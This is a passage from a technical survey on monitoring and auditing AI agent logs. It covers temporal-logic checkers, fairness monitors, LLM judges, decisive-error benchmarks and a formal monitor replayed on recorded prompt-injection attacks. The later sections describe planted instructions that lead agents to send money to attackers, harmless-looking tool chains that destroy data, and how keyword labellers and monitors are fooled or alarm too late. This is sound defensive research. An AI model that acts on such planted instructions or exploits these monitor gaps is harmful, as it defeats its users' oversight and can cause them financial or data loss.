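An auditor with a closed log can also evaluate a rule backwards. Roşu and Havelund described a method for this in *Synthesizing Dynamic Programming Algorithms from Linear Temporal Logic Formulae* (2001). Their program takes an LTL formula and generates a second program that checks the formula against a log in one pass, from the last step to the first.

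At each step, the generated program works out whether each part of the formula is true, using the facts at that step and the results for the step after it. ◇ paid is true if a payment occurs now or if ◇ paid is true at the following step. □ works the same way with "and" in place of "or". Beyond the end of the log, ◇ starts as false and □ as true. The next table shows a log of five steps, in the order in which the program reads them:

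| Step | Fact | ◇ paid | invoice → ◇ paid | □ (invoice → ◇ paid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | report | false | true | true |
| 4 | invoice | false | false | false |
| 3 | paid | true | true | false |
| 2 | read | true | true | false |
| 1 | invoice | true | true | false |

The bottom-right entry shows the verdict on the whole log, that the agent has broken the rule. The fourth column also shows that the invoice at step 4 is responsible and clears the one at step 1. Neither a live monitor nor a replayed one could have cleared the first invoice at step 1, because its payment came two steps later.

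A program that reads the log backwards only has to remember one true-or-false value for each part of the formula, so with m parts it can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the log. A program that reads forwards can reach the same overall verdict using an automaton, but in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

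Rules about the past have the same advantage when a monitor reads forwards. In *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) use a result about reversed languages to construct the automaton for such rules with exponentially less computation. They warn that translating between past-time and future-time formulas is computationally demanding, so people should write the rule in past-time form from the start. This is easy for the invoice rule, which holds on a closed log exactly when no invoice has arrived after the last payment. A live monitor can track that condition with a single bit, but it still can't determine which step will be the last.

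### Two loan applicants

Some violations don't appear in any single log, however long an auditor waits. Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide on loans. A man and a woman each earn $52,000, owe $8,000 and ask for $20,000. Their applications differ only in sex, which the bank's rules say must not affect the decision. The agent approves the man's application and rejects the woman's.

No rule about a single log can detect this correctly. To flag the pair, it would have to flag either the log with the approval or the log with the rejection. But an agent that approves both applicants can produce the first log, and an agent that rejects both can produce the second, so the rule would flag an agent that treats the two applicants equally.

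Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement on a set of histories a *hyperproperty*. For the loan agent it could read

for all histories h and h′: if h ≈ h′, then decision(h) = decision(h′)

where h ≈ h′ means that the two applications match in everything except the protected attribute. Two logs are enough to show a violation, but one is not. Alamdari and colleagues define their properties on a single history, and they list quantitative properties such as fairness as future work.

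With 10,000 applications, there are 49,995,000 pairs to compare. Grouping the applications by everything except the protected attribute avoids most of these comparisons, because only applications in the same group can form a pair. A harder problem is that real applicants rarely match on everything else, so an archive may contain few useful pairs or none. An auditor who can use the agent can test it as well as read its logs, by submitting a real application and a copy with only the sex changed.

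Chance also complicates the comparison. Suppose the agent approves applications like these 90% of the time regardless of sex, with the outcome depending on random choices in the language model. Two identical applications would get different decisions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The pair violates the formula above, which has no exception for chance, but it doesn't show that sex made a difference. To show that, the auditor has to submit both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

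### Several runs of one agent

Repeated runs can also reveal abilities of an agent that a single run may not show. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, study rules about such abilities for software that monitors can only observe from outside. One of their examples is a server that must not be able to close a connection in a state where it can also receive a query. Neither a run that starts with a query nor one that starts with a closure proves a violation by itself. But if both runs started in the same state, together they prove one, because the server could do either in that state.

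An equivalent rule for the invoice agent might be that if it can accept an invoice as genuine, it must not also be able to reject the same invoice as fraudulent. The auditor runs the agent twice, restoring the same mailbox, supplier register and instructions before each run. If the agent accepts the invoice once and rejects it once, it has broken the rule. This holds even if randomness in the model caused the difference, because the rule forbids both outcomes from being possible.

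Combining runs becomes less reliable when the two outcomes come later in the run. Under another rule from Achilleos and colleagues, a server that can answer a query after receiving it must not be able to allocate more memory instead. Suppose one run shows a query followed by an answer, and another shows a query followed by memory allocation. This does not prove a violation, because receiving the query may have led to a different state in each run. The conclusion is valid only if receiving a query always leads to the same state. Similarly, if one invoice run looked up the supplier before an update to the register and another did so afterwards, their different decisions don't show that the agent could have made either decision with the same version of the register.

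Achilleos and colleagues also give a method for calculating from a formula how many runs a monitor needs. The result is a bound on the evidence required, and collecting that many runs does not guarantee finding the problem. If the agent rejects a particular genuine invoice once in a thousand runs, one acceptance and one rejection could prove that it is inconsistent, but an auditor might need thousands of runs to obtain both.

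### Fairness while the agent is running

A single monitor can make some of these comparisons live if it receives the events from every application. The loan decisions then form one history, and the comparison of matching applicants becomes a safety property. The monitor stores each application with its decision. When the agent decides on a new application, the monitor looks for an earlier one that differs only in the protected attribute. If the decisions differ, a gate can hold the second letter, but it can't recall the first letter, even if the agent treated the first applicant badly.

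Since close matches are rare, a live monitor can instead compare groups. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that estimate after every decision how fair a system has been so far. One measure is *demographic parity*, which requires different groups to have the same approval rate. The monitors work without information about the system's internals, but the method assumes that the system's behaviour follows a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next event depend only on the current state. Each estimate comes with an error bound that shrinks as decisions accumulate. In the paper's experiments, which included a simulated bank giving out loans, each update took less than a millisecond.

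Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows roughly how much data this takes. Suppose the decisions are independent and the agent has approved 62% of men and 48% of women, a gap of 14 percentage points. After 100 decisions per group, the margin of error on the gap at 95% confidence is about 30 points, so the agent could still be approving both groups at the same rate. After 1,000 per group, or 2,000 decisions in total, the margin is about 9 points, which rules out equal approval rates at that confidence level. More specialised methods can give tighter bounds, but a small gap will always take many decisions to detect.

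Comparing group approval rates is also different from comparing two matching applicants. An agent can approve 55% of men and 55% of women and still reject individual women whose applications it would have approved from men, if it approves enough other women to keep the rates equal. A gap in approval rates may also come from differences in income that the bank is allowed to consider. Auditors can use the live estimate to decide where to look, then use matched applications to test whether the protected attribute itself affects the decision.

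Checking the estimate after every decision also makes false alarms more likely. The 95% confidence level applies to each estimate separately, not to all 2,000 together. If the bank raises an alarm the first time the margin excludes equal rates, a fair agent therefore has 2,000 opportunities to trigger it by chance. The bank can prevent this by using wider margins designed to hold at every check, but it will then need more decisions to detect the same gap.

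## How well language models judge complete and partial histories

A company that doesn't want to write formulas can give a language model the log and a plain-English version of the rules, and ask which steps broke which rule. This approach, called *LLM-as-a-judge*, needs no labelling function or translation into LTL, and it works for any rule that people can put into words. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with their own method, in which a language model only labels the events and TRAC checks whether their order breaks a rule.

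### Three judges and a labeller

The logs came from language-model agents in three simulated environments. IPC-Trucks is a delivery problem from a planning competition, TextWorld is the cooking game with the knife rule, and ScienceWorld is a text environment for school science experiments. The agents had instructions to follow the rules but sometimes broke them.

| Environment | Agent's task | Rules | Example of a rule | Labelling accuracy |
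|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 3 before package 2 | 0.77–0.79 |
| TextWorld | Prepare a meal | 4 | Examine an item right after taking it | 0.87–0.99 |
| ScienceWorld | Use a thermometer | 5 | Never look around twice in a row | 0.98–0.99 |

Every auditor received the same complete logs. The "zero-shot" judge got only the log and the rules, and had to write one line per action naming any rule the action broke. The "few-shot" judge also got one to three examples for each rule. A third judge got the examples plus the true facts at every step, which a program read from the simulator. In the fourth set-up, the language model labelled each step and the reset version of TRAC produced the verdicts.

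Alamdari and colleagues evaluated each method over 40 runs using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the auditor reports). If a log contains 10 violations and an auditor reports 12, of which 8 are real, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. In the experiments, correct "satisfied" verdicts also count as hits.

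TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments. Small models that only labelled events matched or beat the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run. The paper reports F1 scores only in a bar chart, which shows a clear ranking but not exact margins. The strongest models in the comparison, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both came out in 2025, and newer models may judge better.

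In the table, the smallest of the six models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had a labelling accuracy of 0.87 in TextWorld, and the other five reached 0.98 or 0.99. In IPC-Trucks, all six did badly and were within two points of each other. Since a small open model did about as badly as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cause is probably the task and not the models. The labeller saw one action at a time, and some of the rules depend on whether areas 1 and 2 are empty, which it couldn't tell from an action such as "load package 7 into area 3". If that is the reason, letting the labeller see the earlier actions would help more than using a bigger model.

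### Why true labels did not reliably help

Giving the judges the true facts did not reliably raise their scores. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that the judges have trouble both recognising events and reasoning about their order. This is plausible, because a judge told that the agent paid at step 4 and got approval at step 6 must still track what has happened so far for each rule. TRAC keeps this information in its leftover formula.

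The wording of the prompt weakens the conclusion somewhat. It allows the judge to use the current action, past actions and the facts that are true at the current step. Taken literally, this means the judge can't use the facts from earlier steps and has to work them out again from the actions. TRAC also reads only the current facts, but its formula already contains the consequences of the earlier ones. The test would be fairer if the judge were allowed to use every fact so far.

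The judges also had to apply all 27 rules in a single answer. Delivering 20 packages takes roughly 60 actions, not counting driving, because the agent has to load, unload and deliver each package. That makes about 1,600 combinations of rule and action. This workload may explain some of the judges' errors, and an auditor could reduce it by asking about one rule at a time.

### The same checker provides the right answers

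Alamdari and colleagues scored the auditors against the violations that the reset version of TRAC found when given perfect labels. TRAC with a language model as labeller can therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge also loses points whenever it disagrees with TRAC about what counts as a violation.

The judge would sometimes be right, as in the ScienceWorld case with two opened doors, where the reset version misses the second violation. A judge that reports both violations gets one hit and one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.67, while TRAC with correct labels gets 1.0. It is unclear how often this happened in the logs.

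The experiment also can't show whether the formulas express what people meant by the rules. A program translated the IPC-Trucks rules into LTL, and the researchers translated the others by hand. Suppose they had mistakenly written a formula that gave the agent three steps to use the knife instead of four. The ground truth would then count a cut at the fourth step as too late, TRAC would give the same verdict, and a judge that applied the English rule correctly would be marked wrong. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to find a formula for a vaguely worded rule. To check the formulas independently, people would need to mark violations in a sample of the logs using only the English rules.

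### Longer gaps, more rules and more facts

A second set of experiments tested the judges on synthetic logs, where each step is a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Labelling the steps is trivial. The details are random, so a model can't use everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a payment usually follows an invoice. The judge only has to decide whether the complete log satisfies a rule. Half of the logs do, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

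The simple rule was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), which means that A happens at some point and B happens at a later step. The complex rule had a tree of alternatives. For example, a toucan must appear, then either a crane or a pelican, and so on until a deer appears. The tree has 16 paths, and a log satisfies the rule if it follows any of them, even with other events in between.

Alamdari and colleagues made the task harder in three ways:

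- They increased the gap between the relevant events from 1 step to 1,000. With the simple rule, smaller models began to slip at a gap of about 10 and ended up close to guessing, while the strongest models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, the strongest models got worse too.
- They increased the number of rules from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell as rules were added, mainly for the smaller models with simple rules and for the strongest models as well with complex ones.
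- They put more objects into each step, so that a rule might concern the colour of object 1 and the animal next to object 3. The pattern was the same.

They also tried writing the rules in casual English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added, but none of these reliably helped.

The design makes it hard to identify the cause of each decline. Logs with longer gaps were also longer overall, so the length of the log, rather than the gap, may have caused the drop. For the complex rule, the typical gap also varied with the number of rules: about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five and 40 with twenty. Longer gaps could therefore explain some of the decline from one rule to five, but not any decline from five to twenty.

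The models had to answer without tools. A model that can run code could find A and B with a short script, and then the gap would hardly matter. The results therefore apply only to judges that read the log without tools, and the point at which those judges fail will probably move as models improve.

Alamdari and colleagues did not test TRAC on these logs, reasoning that it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. Its final verdicts are then always right, but if B must follow A and never does, TRAC returns "undecided" instead of "invalid" unless the auditor also treats the log as complete.

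### Stopping a run at the decisive error

An agent that pays before approval has broken the rule whatever happens afterwards, but other mistakes only matter if nobody corrects them. Suppose one agent notes the amount of the $12,400 invoice as $14,200, and a second agent orders the payment. Two histories can be identical up to and including the wrong note and still end differently. In one, the second agent compares the note with the invoice and fixes the error, and in the other it doesn't and the company pays too much.

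*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to catch such mistakes while a run is in progress. It studies multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles pass work to one another. After every step, an auditor sees the prefix and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm, naming the step and the agent at fault. The auditor is meant to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one.

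The researchers collected 1,158 harmless runs and 1,114 failures from maths problems, programming tasks and questions that require web research. About two thirds of the failures contain a planted error. The researchers made these by replacing one step of a successful run with a faulty one, and kept the result only if the run then failed. In one example, a testing agent sees that all tests have passed but reports a bug.

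For the natural failures, GPT-5.4 had to find the error. Five calls to the model suggested steps where the error might be, then three more checked each suggestion, and at least two of the three had to agree. These calls were given the complete run and the correct answer. The auditor gets only a prefix, so it has to predict a label that another model assigned with hindsight.

AgentForesight-7B is a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B with two rounds of extra training. The first used pairs of prefixes that end just before and just after the decisive error, so that the model learned to change its verdict there. The second rewarded it for naming a step close to the right one and for naming the right agent. The test set had 163 failures and 169 harmless runs:

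| Auditor | Decisive step found | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 59.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before the extra training | 36.2% | 46.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, found the exact step in 88 failures, and AgentForesight-7B found it in 97. The difference in false alarms was much larger, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro interrupted 73 harmless runs and AgentForesight-7B interrupted 4. The paper's main score, F1, reflects both differences, with 66.4 for AgentForesight-7B and 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (The published formula leaves out alarms on harmless runs, but the reported scores fit the counts only if precision includes them.) AgentForesight-7B gave no alarm in 38 of the failures, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the same calculation.

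A judge that sees every prefix has many chances to raise a false alarm. The runs in this collection average 11.5 steps. If false alarms were independent and equally likely at each step, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need a false-alarm rate of only about 5% per step to interrupt 43% of harmless runs. For AgentForesight-7B, the rate would be about 0.2% per step. Over 200 steps, even that rate would interrupt about a third of harmless runs. Real alarms aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the benign firing rate will probably be higher on long runs than on short ones.

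The planted errors may also make the task easier. AgentForesight-7B reached F1 scores of 77 in maths and 79 in programming, where about 90% of the failures are planted, but only 49 in web research, where most are natural. However, web research may simply be harder to audit, because a wrong fact from a website is harder to notice than a contradiction between two steps.

### Locating the error after the run

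The idea of the decisive error comes from earlier work on finding mistakes after a run has failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

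The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake until one step remained. The table shows its accuracy when it was not given the correct answer to the task. An algorithm had assembled the team of agents in all but one of the systems, which people had designed by hand.

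| Method | Agent, assembled by algorithm | Step, assembled by algorithm | Agent, built by hand | Step, built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Search by halves | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

GPT-4o is much better at naming the agent when it reads the whole log, but slightly worse at naming the step. According to Zhang, Yin and colleagues, this is because naming the agent requires comparing the behaviour of several agents, while naming the step requires finding one detail, which is hard in a long text. In the algorithm-assembled systems, where logs have at most ten steps, all three methods did worse than random choice at naming the step. In the hand-built system, accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero for the longest logs (93 to 130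 steps).

Having a model read the whole log is more useful than these figures suggest for an auditor who only needs to know where to start reading. When answers within five steps of the right one count as correct, reading the whole log scores 43% in the hand-built system and reading step by step scores 34%. GPT-4o found the exact step in 12% of cases when it first used the whole log to choose an agent and then checked only that agent's steps, compared with 8% when it read step by step, but the combined method used 70% more tokens.

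Results over many logs were more reliable than those for a single log. In the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company could therefore use such a judge to decide which agent to improve first, even if it couldn't trust the explanation of any one failure.

All of these figures come from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not do consistently better, but they are also old. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues later ran newer models on Who&When logs one prefix at a time, and report that AgentForesight-7B found the right step in 57.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 38.1%. These results don't prove that prefixes work better than complete logs. The percentages fit fractions with different denominators, such as 15 of 26 and 16 of 42, so each score may cover only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. In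 that case, AgentForesight-7B found about as many errors as GPT-4.1 but raised fewer alarms.

### What the rest of the run adds

The end of a run can show that it failed. Every log in Who&When records a failed run, so a judge can assume there is an error to find, while a live auditor has to allow that nothing may be wrong. Knowing the correct answer to the task can help further. When GPT-4o read the algorithm-assembled systems' logs step by step, having the answer raised its step accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5%. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the answer helped in every case, but their figures include exceptions, such as a drop from 8.8% to 7.0% in the hand-built system.

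Later steps also show whether an agent corrected a mistake. In one harmless maths run, a tool reports at step 11 that the answer is wrong because 13 is not 11. The checking agent repeats this at step 12, but at step 13 it redoes the calculation and confirms that the answer is 11. AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm before the correction. Three of its four false alarms were of this kind, and someone reading the complete log could have avoided them.

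Such cases are probably more common in practice than in this test. The researchers discarded runs in which the other agents recovered from a planted error, as well as successful runs with tool errors or steps that strayed from the task. The benign firing rate of 2.4% therefore comes from unusually tidy runs, and a company whose agents often make and fix small mistakes should expect more alarms.

Neither paper isolates the value of hindsight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues include one method that reads the complete run, and it scores an F1 of 9.6, less than half of what the same untrained 7B model scores on prefixes. But that method uses a different prompt, written for runs known to have failed, so the low score may have little to do with reading the whole run. In Who&When, reading step by step differs from reading the whole log in the number of calls and the stopping rule, as well as in what the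 model is given. A fair comparison would ask one model the same question about each step of the same logs, once with the later steps included and once without them.

People and models can disagree about which step was decisive even when they see the complete run. In one failed run, the managing agent has to say whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. It wrongly answers "Yes" at step 1 without looking anything up, repeats this at step 2 and then submits it. The labelled decisive error is step 2, so AgentForesight-7B's choice of step 1 counts as a miss, although step 1 fits the definition of the earliest decisive error at least as well. Of the 28 failures in which AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm but named the wrong step, 21 were off by one step.

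## Replaying recorded attacks through a formal monitor

Kekatos and colleagues tested a checker that contains no language model. They took logs that other researchers had published, turned the tool calls into facts by matching keywords, and fed the facts to an existing monitor, MonPoly. MonPoly uses rules written in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends LTL with variables such as "this payee" and time limits such as "within 24 hours".

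### Three collections of logs

Most of the logs come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment in which an agent uses simulated mail, bank accounts, chat channels or travel bookings to carry out a user's task, such as paying a bill. In the attacked runs, something the agent reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send money to the attacker. A program then inspects the agent's answer and the state of the environment to decide whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached their goal. The program doesn't use a language model for this, because the planted text might fool the model too.

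Kekatos and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o runs, 6,680 with an attack and 123 without. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the 6,680 attacked runs. AgentDojo has only 629 combinations of user task and attacker goal, so each appears about ten times with different attack texts, and the 1,931 successes are far from independent. GPT-4o is also an older model, and susceptibility to attacks varies a lot between models, as Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) show in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*.

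The second collection comes from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) and has 483 chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless. In the paper's example, an agent compresses a patent application into a ZIP archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then deletes all ZIP files to free up space, which destroys the only copy. These are constructed attacks, since software planned the chains and tested the calls in simulated environments. STAC contains no harmless runs.

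R-Judge, the third collection, has 571 records of agents at work, 301 labelled unsafe and 270 labelled safe.

### Five rules and a list of keywords

All five rules have the form □ (risky → ◆ approved), where "risky" stands for one class of action:

| Action that needs an earlier approval | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel, purge |
| Switching off a protection | disable, unlock, bypass |
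| Moving money | transfer, purchase, send_money |
| Sending data out | send_email, share, upload |
| Changing a device or setting | execute, adjust, install |

The labelling function uses only the tools' names. A tool with "delete" in its name counts as destructive, and one with "confirm" or "approve" counts as an approval. Calls that match no pattern are dropped, and MonPoly receives the rest in order.

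MonPoly misses the attack in STAC log 395. Every STAC log is an attack, and the harmful step in this one is a deletion. MonPoly raises no alarm because the labeller labels an earlier step as an approval. That step was the agent's own call to a tool named confirm_for_deletion. The labeller labelled it an approval because of the word "confirm", whether or not any person had agreed to the deletion.

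Keyword matching also caused a larger error because the first list of approval words included "ack". It was meant to match "acknowledge" but also matched "invite_user_to_slack". As a result, 595 calls to Slack tools counted as approvals or could silence later alarms in the same run. Fixing this and a similar error with read-only tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign firing rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. The final labels matched Kekatos and colleagues' own labels for 47 of 54 tools.

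The logic itself seems reliable. Three other checkers, one of which uses a different algorithm, raised the same 347 alarms on STAC as MonPoly. All four used the same labels, though, so their agreement can't reveal a labelling error.

### Detection and false alarms

| Logs | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs or safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
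| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The rules do badly on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harmful content, such as leaked private information or dangerous advice, and a tool's name doesn't reveal what a message contains.

The AgentDojo benign firing rate was measured on only 123 harmless runs, so its 95% interval is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. Even the lower end is high for everyday use. Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 runs, 10 of which contain a successful attack. At the measured rates, the rules would flag 7 of the attacks and about 290 of the 990 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the rules to choose which runs a person should review, and advise against using them to block actions.

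The averages combine tasks with very different results. In banking, the rules flag 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is often what the user wants. In travel, they flag 11.1% of harmless runs but only 16.5% of attacks.

Also, 27 of the 124 harmless runs probably gave the agent an attacker's goal as if the user had asked for it. The study started with 124 runs without an attack and excluded one that had no usable tool calls, but AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks. The 27 extra runs equal the number of attacker goals in AgentDojo. The counts match within suites as well, with 25 banking runs for 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, and 46 workspace runs for 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals. Runs with an attacker's goal would trigger the rules more often than ordinary tasks. Based on the number of alarms in each suite, they could account for up to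 22 of the 36 false alarms. If they account for all 22, the rate on the 97 user tasks would be only about 14%.

### When the alarm came

For prevention, the time of the alarm matters as much as whether it comes at all. Kekatos and colleagues therefore checked where the first alarm fell in each attack:

| First alarm | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
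| Only at that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

An auditor who applies the rules to the AgentDojo logs the next day finds the attacks in the first two rows, or 70.1%. An ideal synchronous gate that ends the run at the first alarm also catches 70.1%, because it can still refuse the harmful call itself.

If the monitor is asynchronous and its alarm arrives one call late, the harmful call has already gone through in the 342 attacks of the second row. The monitor can prevent at most the 52.4% in the first row, even though its rules, labels and verdicts are the same as the gate's.

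A longer delay lets more attacks through. Among the 1,012 early alarms, the median lead was one call, so at least half came immediately before the harmful call. If the alarm arrives two calls late, the monitor can prevent at most about 26% of the attacks.

On STAC, the delay matters far more. An auditor or an ideal gate reaches 73.3%, but a monitor that is one call late can prevent at most 11.8%. Li and colleagues designed the chains so that only the last call does harm, which leaves little to flag before it. The 73.3% is higher than the 71.8% in the earlier table because in seven chains the rules flag an earlier call but not the last one. A gate that refused only the flagged calls and let the run continue would not stop the harmful call in those seven.

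These percentages are upper limits on what the rules could prevent. Nobody reran the agents, so the study did not measure prevention. The ideal gate would also have interrupted 29.3% of the harmless runs.

The AgentDojo split depends on how Kekatos and colleagues located the final harmful call, which they don't explain. AgentDojo records whether the attacker succeeded in a run as a whole. They could have used the reference sequence of calls that AgentDojo supplies for each attacker goal. If they instead took the last call of the run, an alarm raised at a harmful payment would count as early whenever the agent went on to finish the user's task, and the 52.4% would be too high.

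### Early alarms for the wrong reason

An alarm can also come before the harmful call but be unrelated to the attack. In the ZIP example, the rule on deletions flags the second call, which deletes the original while the archive still exists. Stopping the agent there would save the document, but the flagged call itself did no damage. In a banking run, a user's own payment can likewise set off an alarm before the attacker's payment does.

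Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *StepShield*, using generated logs of coding agents with a label for the first harmful step. A guardrail with 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but also 78% of the harmless ones. In the harmful runs, its first alarm came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% of its alarms fell on the first harmful step or within three steps after it, about the same as the 24% expected from choosing a step at random. GPT-4.1-mini, judging the same runs step by step, placed 89% of its alarms in that window and flagged 5.6% of the harmless runs.

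Felicia and colleagues give no credit for an alarm before the first harmful step, while Kekatos and colleagues count any such alarm as preventive. Counting this way is reasonable for an upper limit on prevention. But a monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would also score well, so interpreting the 52.4% requires the benign firing rate too.

Language models can stop agents too early as well. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 models read longer and longer prefixes of 1,139 hazardous runs. Each run is marked at the first sign of danger, such as a notice that certain files are critical, and at the step where the harm becomes irreversible, such as a command that skips confirmation and deletes them. A well-timed alarm comes at or after the first mark and before the second. On average, the models stopped the agent before the first sign in 46.6% of runs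 and too late in 0.4%.

GPT-4o did best, raising a well-timed alarm and identifying the right type of hazard in 40.7% of runs. It also placed most of the marks, which people then checked, and this may have helped its score. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may time their alarms better.

### Rules about history without the history

The five rules allow a risky action after an approval, but the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals. Each run has one user message, which sets the task at the start, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. None of the 68 tools it uses in these logs asks for permission either. Since "approved" is false at every step, so is ◆ approved, and the rule simplifies:

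□ (risky → ◆ approved) becomes □ ¬risky

The monitor therefore flags every risky tool call, whatever happened before it. A plain list of risky tools would give the same verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, so we can infer little about the value of temporal logic from the 70.1%. That figure mainly measures how often a successful attack on GPT-4o used a listed tool.

STAC has several user messages per run, and some contain words of approval. But when Kekatos and colleagues searched the messages for clear permission, they found it before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains.

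None of the three collections records when events happened, so they can't be used to test rules with time limits, such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent." The researchers wrote their own logs for this. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This confirms that the monitor can handle time limits, but invented logs can't show how many real attacks such a rule would catch.

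### Payments to known payees

The banking logs do contain one useful piece of history, the account numbers from earlier transactions. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, the account number appears only in the text of an email. A rule that looks only at the type of action has to treat the two payments alike, but this one can separate them:

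□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

Compared with the general rule on moving money, this rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 harmless banking runs (44% to 24%). Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, so it missed 53 more of the 576 successful attacks. A similar rule for mail, which allows messages only to known contacts, reduced false alarms from 7 to 5 of 46 harmless workspace runs and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

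Five fewer false alarms in 25 runs is weak evidence, so the researchers also pooled 700 harmless banking runs from 28 model set-ups. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms and could not have added any, because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags. The pooled runs repeat the same small set of tasks, so the p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻²³, which treats them as independent, overstates the evidence. How much the rule would help at a real company depends on how often the company's agent has to pay somebody new.

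An attacker can plant content in a history that misleads a checker about facts such as which payees are known. Kekatos and colleagues tested one such attack and stopped it by having the checker accept those facts only from lookups the agent had actually made.

### What the log would have to record

These logs lack approvals because of how the attack benchmarks work, but other agent logs contain them. Kekatos and colleagues checked 1,980 logs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and shop customers and must get confirmation before changing an order or booking. The customers send about seven messages per run, and in 52.5% of the runs a customer gives permission before the change.

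None of the 26 tools in τ-bench is an approval tool, so a labeller that reads only tool names would miss all of these confirmations. To catch them, it would have to read the customers' messages, and the approval rules could then separate permitted changes from unpermitted ones. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the researchers could not measure detection on it. A better test would need logs with both attacks and customers who can approve or refuse an action.

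Kekatos and colleagues also propose twelve fields that a log should record for every event:

| Fields | Use in a rule |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Checking deadlines and whether an approval has expired |
| actor, tool, action | Identifying who did what |
| object, recipient | Tying an action to one invoice or one payee |
| approval_id, session_id | Linking an action to its approval and to the right run |
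| source, trust_domain | Distinguishing a bank's record from text in an email |
| state_before, state_after | Checking what the action changed |

The three collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient, but lack most of the other fields. Recording all twelve should take little extra work, because the software that runs the agent has the information when the agent calls a tool. For the invoice agent, an approval_id shared by the manager's answer and the payment would show which invoice "Fine, go ahead" refers to, so the labeller would no longer have to guess. The two state fields would distinguish a completed payment from a refused one.

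The fields don't help if the agent has nobody to ask. In AgentDojo, approval_id would stay empty in every run, because the only user message comes before the agent proposes anything.

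## What a live monitor needs in order to prevent harm

The approval rules could have stopped at most 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks with an ideal gate, and at most 52.4% with a monitor that reacted one call late. Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate, and how close a real gate comes to its limit depends on what information it receives and how engineers have connected it to the agent.

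### Rules a gate can enforce

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule.

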